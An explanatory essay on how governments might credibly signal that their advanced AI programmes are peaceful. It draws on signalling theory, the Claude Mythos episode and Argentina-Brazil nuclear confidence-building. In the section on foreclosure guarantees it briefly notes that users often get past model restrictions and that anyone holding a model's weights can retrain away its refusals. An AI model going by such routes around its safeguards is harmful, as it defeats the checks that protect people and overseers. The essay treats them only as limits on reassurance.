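# How states can show that their advanced AI is not meant as a weapon

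## Why is it hard to tell a powerful AI programme from a hostile one?

In international politics, reassurance is action a government takes to convince a rival that it plans no harm. Artificial intelligence (AI) has become a subject of such efforts because the most capable general models, or frontier models, do many kinds of work. One model can write business software, summarise biology papers, sort intercepted messages and look for weak points in a foreign power grid. Technology with both civilian and military uses is called dual use, and AI is an extreme case. Methods for planning supermarket deliveries can also coordinate a swarm of drones.

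A government that worries about a foreign AI programme has to estimate both capability (what the state or its models can do) and intent (what the foreign government means to do with that capability, now or later). Outsiders can judge capability roughly by counting chips, reading published test scores or using the product. Intent leaves fewer traces, and it can change with an election or a new minister. Older military equipment often gave a clue to intent, since a country that builds hundreds of landing craft is probably planning a landing, but a building full of AI chips gives no comparable clue.

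### The security dilemma

Suspicion can grow even between two states that want only to be safe, because steps that one takes for its own safety make the other feel less safe. The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed this problem, known as the security dilemma, in a 1978 article. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from the RAND research organisation and the University of Pennsylvania, applies the idea to AI.

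In Sarah Kreps's account, a government that sees its rival acquire a new capability cannot tell whether it is meant for defence or attack. Misplaced trust could be fatal, so the government assumes the worst and builds up its own forces. The rival, equally unsure, sees the build-up as a threat and expands its forces further. Eventually one side may conclude that it should strike soon, before its enemy grows stronger. Kreps points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

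AI makes it harder to guess whether a rival's programme is hostile, she argues. States can count missiles by satellite, but progress in AI depends on datasets, private code and computing clusters, which outsiders cannot easily measure. Companies also do much of the leading work on their own timetables, so a commercial decision can alarm other states even if no government meant it to.

### A model that finds software flaws

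Computer security is one example. Some mistakes in programs, called vulnerabilities, let an outsider do things the owner never permitted, such as reading private files or switching off a machine. Defenders look for vulnerabilities so they can fix them with a patch, while attackers look for them so they can write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the mistake. Both do the same work until they find one, and sometimes for a while afterwards, because a defender may write an exploit to prove that the flaw is real. A model that gets better at finding vulnerabilities therefore becomes more useful to both.

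Finding a software flaw can serve defence or attack, depending on what the finder does next. If the finder reports it and the software's maker issues a patch, everyone who installs the patch is safer, including users in rival countries. A finder who keeps quiet can use the flaw to break into systems that still have it. People make that choice in private, and they may choose differently from one flaw to the next.

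In April 2026 the American company Anthropic gave more than 40 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds vulnerabilities on its own, so that they could strengthen their defences. The programme, Project Glasswing, left China out. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports the reaction of Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360. Zhou told a Beijing conference in June that Mythos had made finding flaws a hundred times faster, and likened it to a "cyber nuclear weapon". He said American organisations could use it to scan Chinese systems, while the Chinese could not even look at it. He called for a Chinese equivalent to deter the United States, as nuclear powers deter one another. Zhou's company sells security, so he has a commercial reason to emphasise the threat. Still, his speech closely follows Jervis's sequence, because he responded to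 a tool shared for defence by calling for a Chinese weapon.

*China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese officials, too, privately feared in August that the model could become an offensive cyber weapon, at a time when China was publicly championing cheap and open AI. Bloomberg's account, carried in Ukrainian by InternetUA as *Китай дедалі більше хвилюється щодо ШІ-моделі Mythos перед самітом Трампа і Сі* (2026), adds that officials asked why Anthropic refused China access even for ordinary purposes. Granting access would give a rival the model's offensive capabilities along with its defensive ones, but refusing it looks like hoarding.

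In September the head of China's Ministry of State Security, Chen Yixin, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to the country's critical infrastructure. He based the warning on the models' capabilities alone and did not allege that anyone had used either of them against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*).

Americans have reasons for the same fear. Martin reported that, days before Chen's article, Anthropic had described a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to look for vulnerabilities and found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Leaked documents from earlier in the year appeared to show a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure. Chen did not mention China's own offensive operations, which Beijing routinely denies.

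The New York Times reviewed more than 100 Chinese studies and found military researchers who feared that American AI could help find and strike China's nuclear missiles (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*). A state that relies on hidden missiles to deter attack has reason to worry about any technology that could help find them, whoever develops it and for whatever purpose.

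### Why rivals treat a company's model as state power

A foreign government may see the products of a private company such as Anthropic as evidence of the American government's plans. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States could convince adversaries that it will not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, explains why. The state can buy what companies make. In 2025 the US Department of Defense announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million, and private contractors already build most American weapons. The state may also form closer ties with AI companies in future. Even if it does not, adversaries may wrongly believe that the ties are close.

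Their evidence for that mistaken belief is the Chinese military's response to AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind that beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016. In *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, a 2025 Columbia University dissertation, Xiao examined more than 11,000 Chinese military publications using the synthetic control method, which combines comparison cases that an event did not affect to estimate what would have happened without it. After AlphaGo's win, military AI publications by China's armed forces rose well above that estimate. Xiao calls AlphaGo a "Sputnik moment" for China, a reference to the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957.

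Xiao found that the researchers repeatedly connected DeepMind's abilities with American state power and, in the passage that Patell and Guest quote, "viewed private firms' capabilities as an extension of state capabilities". AlphaGo had no military function, and the people who built it worked mostly in Britain. The publications show that China's military specialists drew conclusions about the American government without proof that it had ordered the work, though they do not show what China's leaders believed.

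Americans make a similar inference about China, with better reason. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) found that nearly three-quarters of 338 companies and institutions supplying AI to the Chinese military reported no state ownership. Knowing that a company is formally independent of the state therefore gives a rival little idea of who will end up using its work.

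### The dangers that reassurance addresses

The mildest consequence of this uncertainty is worst-case planning, in which a government that cannot see a rival's purpose prepares for the most dangerous one. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher and contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that commercial and military competition over a dual-use technology encourages such planning. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's September 2026 article *Trump-Xi Summit* extends the idea to biology, where it says perception may drive the risk of AI-assisted bioweapons more than capability does.

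States that expect the worst also hurry, because a government that thinks its rival is about to pull ahead will be tempted to skip careful testing and tight security, which take time. Brundage already sees this pattern among companies. By 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each written into their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did so. Patell and Guest warn that foreign governments might develop and deploy AI more recklessly to keep pace with the United States.

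Kreps and Brundage disagree about the speed of the AI race. Kreps thinks a fast, visible advance would be safer than a long, murky one, because uncertainty leads states to misjudge each other. Brundage thinks speed itself causes accidents and crises. But both want rivals to have reliable evidence to judge by. Kreps would have them watch published test results and computing use, while Brundage wants common safety standards that outsiders can check.

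The gravest danger is preventive attack, which aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Karl Mueller, in the same collection by Kreps and colleagues, lists laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power lines, the models themselves and even researchers as possible targets. An attacker could use anything from missiles to sabotage too subtle for the victim to tell who did it. Mueller argues that the decision to attack depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. He compares a China that expected to lose the race decisively with Japan in 1941, which entered a disastrous war out of desperation.

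It is unclear how likely such an attack is. Mueller points out that China might be content to follow closely behind and learn from American work through espionage, in which case an attack would be self-defeating. It is also doubtful that AI would bring the overwhelming lead that an attacker would fear. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington research institute CNAS, says that even human-level AI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance.

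A rival's uncertainty makes reassurance easier. Patell and Guest observe that a rival may be unsure whether a decisive lead is possible, whether the United States will get one and whether it would use one to destroy other states. A government unsure of all three needs only enough confidence in American intentions to prefer waiting to war, not complete proof that they are good. Reassurance would also serve the United States, which would suffer badly in such a war even if it won.

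### Brundage's call for credible signals

Before the American election of November 2024, Brundage had already made the general case in an essay. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, asked governments, companies and researchers to treat the problem as urgent. By benignness he means that an AI system, or the organisation behind it, is not a significant danger to third parties. Outsiders should be able to hold four beliefs with high confidence:

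- The developer or user of the AI will not cause a catastrophe by accident, enable others to cause one, or guard its technology so poorly that thieves could.
- Its statements about how it tests for risks and reduces them are complete and accurate.
- Its statements about how people use the technology, and what it forbids them to do, are complete and accurate.
- It has no current plan to harm others deliberately, and a change of plan would produce visible signs early enough for others to act.

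A state could have secure laboratories and honest test reports and still alarm its neighbours, because these show only what the programme is like now. The neighbours also want some assurance that they could tell if the state later changed its plans.

Brundage argues that a powerful AI programme is hard to tell from a hostile one partly because AI is a general-purpose technology, so a state that uses it harmlessly now could still use it to do harm later. Also, the information that would show whether a programme is hostile may expose military secrets, private data or a company's intellectual property. Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests showed that a manufacturer can deceive examiners even about a car, a far narrower product. He takes some encouragement from nuclear and chemical inspections, in which outsiders visit sensitive sites under rules that protect the host's other secrets. AI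 also depends on large quantities of chips, which outsiders can try to track.

Brundage proposes first working out what information would convince an outsider without revealing too much. Governments would then track computing power, combine several ways of checking, pay whistleblowers who expose false claims, and run public trials of the whole system. He does not expect every state to want this. Some will prefer to look dangerous because fear can deter, and others will refuse to accept the limits on their actions that a convincing signal may require. He also leaves economic rivalry out of his definition, so a country that fears only being outcompeted is not owed this kind of reassurance.

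### The kinds of measure

A transparency measure is any step, such as making a declaration, hosting a visit or sharing a test result, that lets a rival see something it otherwise could not. A confidence-building measure, such as a hotline or advance notice of military exercises, is a modest, often voluntary step that reduces misreading between rivals without limiting weapons. Verification means checking a declaration or promise against evidence that the declaring state does not fully control. For example, a government might declare that it keeps AI away from its nuclear launch systems, and foreign inspectors could begin to verify this by examining records that the government had no chance to select or alter.

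States have four broad options. They can share the results of evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. They can declare limits on the research they will pursue or the uses they will allow. Their laboratories can exchange visits, hold talks between safety teams or do joint research. States can also borrow measures from arms control, such as hotlines, advance notice of major model releases, negotiated limits and inspection of the computers that run AI.

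## What makes a promise of peaceful intent believable?

A government can easily announce that its AI programme is peaceful. A government planning an attack has good reason to say the same, so a rival learns little from the announcement. Political scientists call such statements cheap talk. A costly signal is an action that a hostile state would find harder or more expensive to take than a peaceful state would, so a rival can learn from it.

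To judge a signal of peaceful intent, a state's neighbours need to work out how much more likely a peaceful state is than a hostile one to send it. Expense alone does not make a signal informative, because a rich and hostile state might spend billions on an AI safety laboratory if the spending made its neighbours less wary.

### A worked example

Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is hostile. It can picture 100 states that look alike from outside, 70 of them peaceful and 30 hostile. If 90% of the peaceful states and 80% of the hostile ones would sign a declaration of good intentions, then 63 peaceful and 24 hostile states sign. Hostile states are 24 of the 87 signatories, or about 28%, so seeing its rival sign should lower the government's estimate by only about two percentage points.

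Now suppose the rival does something that hostile states would rather avoid, such as letting foreign inspectors into any of its data centres at short notice. If 90% of peaceful states but only 20% of hostile ones would agree to that, 63 peaceful and 6 hostile states open their doors, and the chance that such a state is hostile falls to 6 in 69, or about 9%. The arithmetic is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

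P(hostile | signal) = (0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.09

Refusing inspection is also evidence about a state's intent. Of the 31 states that keep the inspectors out, 24 are hostile, so a refusal raises the probability that a state is hostile from 30% to 77%. A peaceful government that closes its data centres to inspectors only to protect trade secrets would therefore come under much more suspicion.

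A second signal of the same strength would lower the 9% to about 2% if it were independent of the first. If a hostile state could fake two inspections with the same trick, the second would add little to the first.

These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Theories of signalling are meant to explain when hostile states would avoid an action that peaceful states are willing to take.

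### Building trust in steps

Cooperating with a rival is risky because the rival may take advantage. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, the political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000) found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to run that risk for the sake of cooperation.

His model has two rounds. In each, two states choose at the same moment whether to cooperate, and neither knows whether the other is peaceful or hostile. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrate the incentives with these payoffs:

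| Outcome | Value to a peaceful state | Value to a hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It exploits the other's cooperation | 1 | 2 |
| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| The other exploits its cooperation | −1 | −1 |

Peaceful and hostile states lose equally from being cheated. But only a hostile state prefers cheating to cooperation, so only a hostile state gives something up by cooperating.

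This difference shows only when the stakes of the first round are neither too small nor too large. If they are tiny, a hostile state will cooperate to win trust and then cheat when more is at stake, and if they are huge, even a peaceful state will not dare to go first. Offensive realists, who hold that states must always assume the worst of each other, argue that the right conditions between these extremes rarely occur. Kydd replied that a suitable middle range always exists, and that deeper mistrust only means starting with smaller stakes.

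The payoffs in the table show where that range lies. Suppose the first round matters α times as much as the second, and each state thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is peaceful. Suppose also that a peaceful state cooperates in the second round only with a partner that cooperated in the first.

- A peaceful state that cooperates in the first round can expect 2/3 over the two rounds, while one that refuses can expect α/3. It cooperates if α is below 2.
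- A hostile state that cheats at once can expect 2α/3, while one that pretends to be peaceful can expect (2 − α)/3. It gives up pretending if α is above 2/3.

The first round therefore has to be between two-thirds and twice as important as the second. Within those limits, only peaceful states cooperate at the start, so each side learns whether the other is peaceful. In AI diplomacy, a joint workshop on weather forecasting would probably be too trivial a first step, and opening the newest military laboratory too dangerous. Access to one large commercial data centre might fall in between.

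Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, almost all undergraduates, at Purdue University. A computer paired them at random and gave each the payoffs of a peaceful or hostile player. The first-round stakes ranged from a fifth of the second round's to double. At the lowest stakes, peaceful players made up less than 60% of those who cooperated in the first round. At the highest stakes the figure was nearly 85%, but far fewer people cooperated. Pairs of peaceful players were most likely to end up cooperating when the first-round stakes were intermediate, as Kydd predicted.

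Students in the experiment reassured each other much less often than Kydd's model implies. When trust began low, 60–80% of peaceful pairs still ended in conflict, even at intermediate stakes. Players who saw a good signal remained more doubtful than they should have been. Students playing for a dollar may behave differently from ministers, but the result counts against Kydd's claim that initial mistrust need not prevent reassurance.

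States are sometimes right to doubt a promise of peaceful intent. Kydd (2007), in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, argued that most of the mistrust in the Cold War was justified because the Soviet Union was not trustworthy. A method that lets peaceful states recognise each other will also expose hostile ones.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make their words credible. They can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they break their word. For instance, a president who abandons a public promise may face angry voters, a penalty political scientists call an audience cost. Leaders can also sink costs by spending money upfront that they cannot recover, such as by mobilising troops.

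Fearon mainly studied threats. He found that states do better on average by tying their hands, which means making a commitment they would be penalized for breaking, than by spending money up front to show resolve. A state that ties its hands and keeps its word avoids the penalty. However, tying hands also makes war more likely, because leaders who have staked their reputations on a threat may have to carry it out. A promise of restraint has the opposite effect, because the leader is penalized for attacking.

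It is uncertain how large such penalties are in practice. Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues note in *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) that many studies find signs of audience costs, but there is less evidence of costs large enough to bind a government. There is even less evidence on reassurance. Patell and Guest cite one survey experiment, from which Takei concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible.

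Governments may also dislike tying their hands at all. In the 1950s, the economist Thomas Schelling popularised the idea that states can make their promises credible by tying their hands, and scholars have since used it to explain alliances, small garrisons abroad and much else in the Cold War. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that this explanation is wrong because leaders fear being dragged into the wrong war and so make commitments that leave them a way out. His cases concern promises to fight, but a government that guards its freedom to stay out of wars will probably also guard its freedom to use a powerful technology.

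Sawada and his co-authors propose a different kind of commitment, again for threats. Before a state knows how much it will care about a future dispute, it adopts a rule that fixes which visible action it will take in each case. It remains free to fight or back down, and gives up only its choice of how to communicate. The action can require little sacrifice because rivals know the rule and use it to interpret the action. A state might even show resolve by doing nothing if the rule required only irresolute states to act.

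One suggestion is that laws or automated systems could enforce such a rule. They might also help reassure rivals. A law could, for example, require a government to notify its rivals whenever it moved a civilian computing centre to military work. This would partly meet Brundage's demand that a change of plan produce early visible signs. It would work only if the government could not quietly repeal or ignore the law, which is hard to guarantee in a country with weak courts and a state-controlled press.

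### Four kinds of cost

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that Fearon's two methods differ in when the state bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what the state does later. Combining these differences gives four possible methods, of which scholars had studied only two. Quek named the others instalment costs and reducible costs.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | If it keeps its promise | An example in AI |
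|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays nothing | Pledging publicly to test models before release |
| Sunk costs | Now | The money is still gone | Building a large centre for testing models |
| Instalment costs | Later, often year after year | It still pays | Accounting for the chips in its data centres |
| Reducible costs | Now | It recovers some or all of the cost | Leaving chips in another country as a deposit |

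Most real signals combine several kinds of cost. Quek gives the example of an American nuclear base abroad, where building the base is a sunk cost and guarding and maintaining it for decades are instalment costs. His example of a reducible cost is bomb shelters, which are expensive to build but make a later war less damaging, so a government that builds them is more believable when it threatens to fight. To reassure others, a state needs the opposite, an expense that it recovers by staying at peace.

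Quek tested the four kinds of signal in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults. They read that one country had threatened another with war over a piece of territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated, from 0 to 6, how likely the country was to carry it out. With sunk costs, the average rating was 3.42 at a cost of 0, 2.99 at 2 and 4.27 at 10. The small drop at 2 could be chance, but the low cost clearly did not make the threat more credible. Tied hands produced the same pattern, and instalments had a weak effect even when they were high.

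Reducible costs were the exception. The rating rose from 3.11 to 4.04 to 4.95 as the cost went up, so even a small deposit helped. Quek suggests that people readily believe someone who stands to get money back by keeping their word. The experiment used unnamed countries, abstract costs and threats instead of assurances, so it only hints that, with AI, a government would do better to put down a modest deposit than to make a modest sacrifice.

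Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner had already applied the four kinds to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief from CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University. Their examples of tying hands were public policy statements, votes in international bodies and pledges to test models. They counted licensing rules and test facilities as sunk costs, and continuing verification of AI systems as an instalment cost. Their reducible costs included research into interpretable models, whose workings people can follow.

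Several of these measures would do little to separate peaceful states from hostile ones. An army that wants dependable AI weapons also needs test facilities and would like to understand how its models reach their decisions. Patell and Guest make a similar point about research into getting models to follow instructions. Developers and governments want that research anyway, so funding it reveals little about a state's plans. Accounting for chips is more promising, because a state with a secret military programme would have more to hide.

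The brief looks at three cases: military AI and autonomy, the US government's promotion of "democratic AI" that respects rights and privacy, and companies' releases of language models. In these cases, signals had unintended effects that simple models leave out. Promoting democratic AI showed that the United States was committed to certain values, but it risked alienating partners who did not share them and exposed Washington to charges of hypocrisy. Companies may also send signals without meaning to, and their interests can conflict with those of their home governments.

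Imbrie and his co-authors recommend that officials and company leaders send compatible messages and that governments practise signalling with allies and competitors in tabletop exercises. Like Brundage, they warn that transparency can conflict with privacy and security.

### When one side might become overwhelmingly strong

In the usual theory, both states remain strong enough to hurt each other. Patell and Guest consider what would happen if AI gave the United States a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. A rival that foresaw this might attack first. To prevent that, the United States would have to convince the rival in advance that it would leave the rival alone once the rival could no longer defend itself.

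A promise of peaceful intent faces two obstacles. The first, called the power shift problem, is that present behaviour and penalties may mean little once the balance of power has changed. A country that behaves well while others can punish it may behave differently when they cannot. Financial penalties that seem vast today may also look trivial to a country whose economy AI has transformed.

The type shift problem is that a state's intentions can change, whereas signalling models usually assume that a state is either peaceful or hostile and stays that way. New people take office, and the same people may develop new ambitions once domination becomes possible. No official has ever held that much power, so a rival has no record to judge from when predicting how anyone would use it.

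Sunk costs fail badly as signals in these conditions, as Patell and Guest prove with a short game. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a preventive war would cost the United States 20, and an aggressive American government would gain 50 by exploiting its lead. The government can pay for a signal that persuades the rival not to attack. A peaceful government would pay up to 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 70, because it would avoid the war and gain 50 as well. An aggressive government will pay any price that a peaceful one would, so the rival learns nothing from seeing the money spent. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

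The same difficulty arises in Kydd's model, where the first round had to be at least two-thirds as important as the second when trust stood at one in three. If the second round is a contest for lasting dominance, no data centre visit or joint project today is nearly important enough, and a hostile state can cooperate for years without giving up much. Yoder and Haynes cite later models in which reassurance stays possible while power is shifting. Patell and Guest's result is harsher partly because they assume that a state with a decisive advantage could attack at almost no risk.

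Tying hands works better in their game, though it does not reveal who is peaceful, because both kinds of government make the promise. Both also keep it if the penalty for breaking it exceeds the gain from aggression. With the numbers above, the penalty would have to be at least 50. Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary audience costs are that high. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country profited, and foreign governments would have lost most of their means of retaliation. A country that ruled by force would still lose the goodwill it could have had as a prosperous and trusted power, but Patell and Guest do not expect that loss to be a large enough penalty.

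Some proposals would raise the penalty for breaking a promise of peaceful intent through American institutions. Congress could insist on being consulted before any use of force against a foreign state. It could also close the exceptions that let presidents hide covert operations from most of its members, in some cases indefinitely. Such laws would need careful wording. One past bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and would last more than a week, and an AI-enabled first strike might meet neither condition.

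A deposit, or escrow, would attach a material penalty to breaking the promise. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it had little control over and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. The chips could stay abroad indefinitely, which is an advantage because an aggressive government could delay its attack until a deposit with a fixed return date came back. However, a country with a decisive advantage might accept losing some chips, or try to take them back by force. To retake them, it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time, because the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack.

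Patell and Guest also consider penalties that take effect automatically. For example, evidence of an American first strike might trigger a power cut at important military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar mechanism, under which United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. An automatic penalty is harder for a government to evade, but an enemy could forge the evidence that sets it off.

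### Removing the option to attack

A government that faces a penalty for attacking can still attack if it is willing to accept the penalty. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a step that would make the attack itself very difficult or impossible. A rival that was certain such a guarantee was in place would not need to guess what future American leaders might want, and neither the power shift nor the type shift would matter.

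One form of guarantee would limit what the AI models can or will do. Developers could remove dangerous abilities, such as designing new weapons or mounting devastating cyberattacks, or they could train the models to refuse to use those abilities against other states, for instance by writing respect for sovereignty into the instructions that govern their behaviour. Neither method is reliable at present. Dangerous abilities tend to develop alongside general ones, and users regularly get models to do what their developers have forbidden. Anyone who holds a model's parameters can also cheaply retrain it to stop refusing.

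Even a guarantee that worked would be hard to prove. The rival would have to confirm that every powerful model it knew about had the promised limits, and that no others were hidden. Ruling out hidden models might require tracking most of the large computing centres in the United States. A guarantee would also have to cover the inventions and successor models that a restricted model helped to produce.

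Another form would apply to weapons. In 1987 Eric Drexler, a writer on future technology, described "active shields", which are weapons with built-in limits that prevent or restrict their use in attack. A strict version could fire only after the enemy had fired first. American nuclear weapons already have locks that stop individuals from using them without authority, but the military as a whole can still launch them. Active shields would reassure others only if they made up a large part of the arsenal and outsiders could check that no one had removed the limits. The weapons would also need to recognise an attack without being fooled by either side. Patell and Guest think a geographical limit would be simpler, because a missile can determine its location more easily than who started a war.

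Patell and Guest call escrow, active shields and automatic penalties speculative, and think it very unlikely that the United States would accept them today. All three would require a state to give up some control over its national defence. Patell and Guest would begin with diplomacy, legal changes and limits on models, and hope that several weak measures together would be enough. By the earlier arithmetic, this depends on the measures being independent, so five promises would be worth little more than one if a single new president could cancel them all at once.

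### How much reassurance is enough?

Patell and Guest base their reply to pessimists on the rival's uncertainty about American power and intentions. The rival may also expect any American advantage to be temporary, in which case American promises would have to hold only until the rival caught up.

A simple model shows how much these doubts matter. Let q be the chance, in the rival's estimation, that the other state will gain a decisive advantage, and h the chance that it would then use it with hostile intent. Let L be the rival's loss if that happened and W the cost to the rival of going to war now. The rival attacks if

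q × h × L > W

If L is 100 and W is 20, a rival that is sure the advantage is coming (q = 1) holds back only while h is below 0.2. Patell and Guest's appendix has the same threshold for a rival that fears a restrained government may turn aggressive. If the rival instead puts q at 0.3, h can rise to almost 0.67 before war looks worthwhile. If q is below 0.2, the rival will not attack even if it is certain that the state is hostile.

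The government in the first example put the chance that its rival is hostile at 30%. If it is sure that the advantage is coming, its expected loss is 30, so it attacks. A declaration of good intentions lowers the expected loss to about 28, and the government still attacks. Inspections lower it to about 9, which is enough to prevent the attack. If the government puts the chance of the advantage at only 30% (q = 0.3), its expected loss is 9 before the rival has sent any signal.

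Changes of government can undo much of what inspections achieve. Suppose inspections have brought the chance that a state is hostile now down to 9%, but 15% of peaceful governments would turn hostile once they had the advantage. Then h, the overall chance of hostility, is about 22%. A rival that is certain the state will gain the advantage attacks after all, while one that puts the chance of that at 30% (q = 0.3) still waits.

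The model assumes that an attack would succeed, although bombing data centres might delay a programme by only a year or two. An attack with half a chance of success would be worth half as much, which makes waiting more attractive. But the model also includes only one kind of attack. With sabotage, the attacker might lose only 2 instead of 20, and then h would have to stay below 0.02 if q were 1, or below about 0.07 if q were 0.3. Reassurance that was good enough to prevent a war could therefore easily fail to prevent sabotage.

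This calculation also leaves out timing. A government that can still attack next year may prefer to wait and learn more, but one that thinks its last chance is passing may act on weaker suspicions. A government might also have options besides attacking or waiting, such as stealing the technology or building its own. Leaders also do not calculate this way. Even the players in Yoder and Haynes's experiment, who knew the exact odds and payoffs, cooperated less than the theory predicted.

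The model also treats q and h as separate, although one action can change both. Patell and Guest suggest, for example, that the Pentagon could tighten oversight of secret weapons that AI had helped to design. A rival might see this as a sign of restraint, but it might equally conclude that such weapons were on the way. If h fell from 0.3 to 0.2 but q rose from 0.3 to 0.6, the rival's expected loss would rise from 9 to 12, and the attempt at reassurance would have made war more likely.

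## When have states kept a dangerous capability and still reassured a rival?

In the 1980s Argentina and Brazil each learned to enrich uranium at plants they had built in secret. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of the metal that sustains a nuclear chain reaction. The same machines can enrich uranium slightly, for power station fuel, or highly, for the core of a bomb. Both countries kept the technology, yet each became confident that the other was not building a bomb. In 1991 they created a joint inspectorate to maintain that confidence.

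Attempts at reassurance have gone less well with biological weapons. The Soviet Union joined a convention that banned them but carried on a secret programme. Russia later opened some of its laboratories to American and British experts, but the visits soon stopped and suspicions remained.

### Two secret enrichment plants

Argentina and Brazil had competed for influence in South America since colonial times, and in the 1970s generals governed both. Each country's armed forces had plans for a war against the other. Both governments rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and stayed out of a regional treaty that bans the weapons from Latin America. They believed the treaties would hinder independent nuclear development and freeze an unequal distribution of the technology, as Zaccato (2025) explains in *Un arduo camino a la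 cooperación*.

American intelligence thought a nuclear arms race between Argentina and Brazil was a real possibility. *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler, 2015) gives a detailed account of why it never happened. The book records a 2012 conference at which retired officials from both countries answered historians' questions, with declassified documents to help them remember.

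In the 1970s Argentina and Brazil quarrelled mainly over water, because Brazil was building the Itaipu dam on the Paraná River just upstream of Argentina. They settled that dispute in 1979, and their military rulers signed a first nuclear cooperation agreement in May 1980. The agreement built on earlier work by nuclear officials. Dunlap (2021), in *Rethinking Nuclear Cooperation in Argentina's and Brazil's Competition for Prestige, 1972–1980*, found that these officials made unexpected progress towards technical cooperation even while their governments were at odds.

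American pressure gave Argentina and Brazil a common grievance and led them to do some of their nuclear work in secret. The Carter administration suspended supplies of enriched uranium for a reactor that Argentina was building in Peru. Argentina responded by secretly building an enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia. In Brazil the army, navy and air force each ran nuclear laboratories outside international inspection.

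Argentina announced in November 1983 that it could enrich uranium, after its president had told Brazil in a personal letter. The news surprised Brazilian officials, but a diplomat at their Buenos Aires embassy studied the electricity supply around the enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu and concluded that the plant could not get enough power to enrich uranium on a significant scale. Argentina could not easily have faked this limit, which made it better evidence than a courteous letter that any government could have sent.

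Brazil had to explain itself in August 1986, when the newspaper Folha de São Paulo reported that the air force had drilled deep shafts for nuclear tests at Cachimbo, in the north. The Brazilian government sent Argentina an unofficial note saying the shafts were for storing nuclear waste. Argentine officials were bewildered, and some thought Brazil might one day use the shafts for a test, but they asked for no further proof and made no public complaint. Brazil could have sent the same note even if it were false, but it worked because relations were already good, as the Argentine official then in charge of nuclear affairs recalled at the conference.

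### What the presidents saw

By then both countries had civilian presidents, Raúl Alfonsín in Argentina and José Sarney in Brazil. In July 1987 Alfonsín took Sarney to Pilcaniyeu. When Brazil enriched uranium later that year, Sarney sent an ambassador to Buenos Aires with a letter for Alfonsín before announcing the news publicly. Argentina greatly appreciated the gesture, according to the Wilson Center, a research institution in Washington. Alfonsín visited the Brazilian plant, at the Aramar centre in Iperó, in April 1988. A joint declaration from that year describes his visit as fundamentally important. In November 1988 Sarney visited Argentina's reprocessing plant at Ezeiza, designed to separate plutonium from used reactor fuel.

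No international inspector had access to the enrichment plants at the time. The presidents brought technical advisers, who could see where the work was done and get some idea of its scale. But a guided tour could not show how much uranium a plant had enriched, where the material had gone or whether the host had another plant.

Carasales (1995), an Argentine ambassador who knew many of the negotiators, insists in *The Argentine-Brazilian Nuclear Rapprochement* that the two countries exchanged visits, not inspections. He notes that their agreements repeatedly mentioned trust but did not contain the words "inspection" or "control" until 1989. Argentina had proposed mutual inspections in 1985, but Brazil refused and agreed only to a working group. The head of Brazil's nuclear commission even advised President Sarney against exchanging visits, because he feared they would lead to demands for more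 openness.

The visits were fairly weak evidence of peaceful intent, because a government with a bomb programme could have shown a visiting president one plant and hidden the rest. They were more useful as an early step of the kind Kydd's model supports. Opening a secret plant carried some risk, since a rival that knows the plant's location and layout can watch it more closely or plan to bomb it.

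Brazil's technical success made the next steps easier. Sarney's envoy Rubens Ricupero recalled that while Argentina was ahead, it was hard to persuade the sceptics in Brazil's nuclear establishment to accept limits. Once Brazil could enrich uranium too, he said, "it was as if we had tied the game". Here, a second state's gaining a dangerous capability helped to end the competition, though it could as easily have made matters worse if either state had wanted a bomb.

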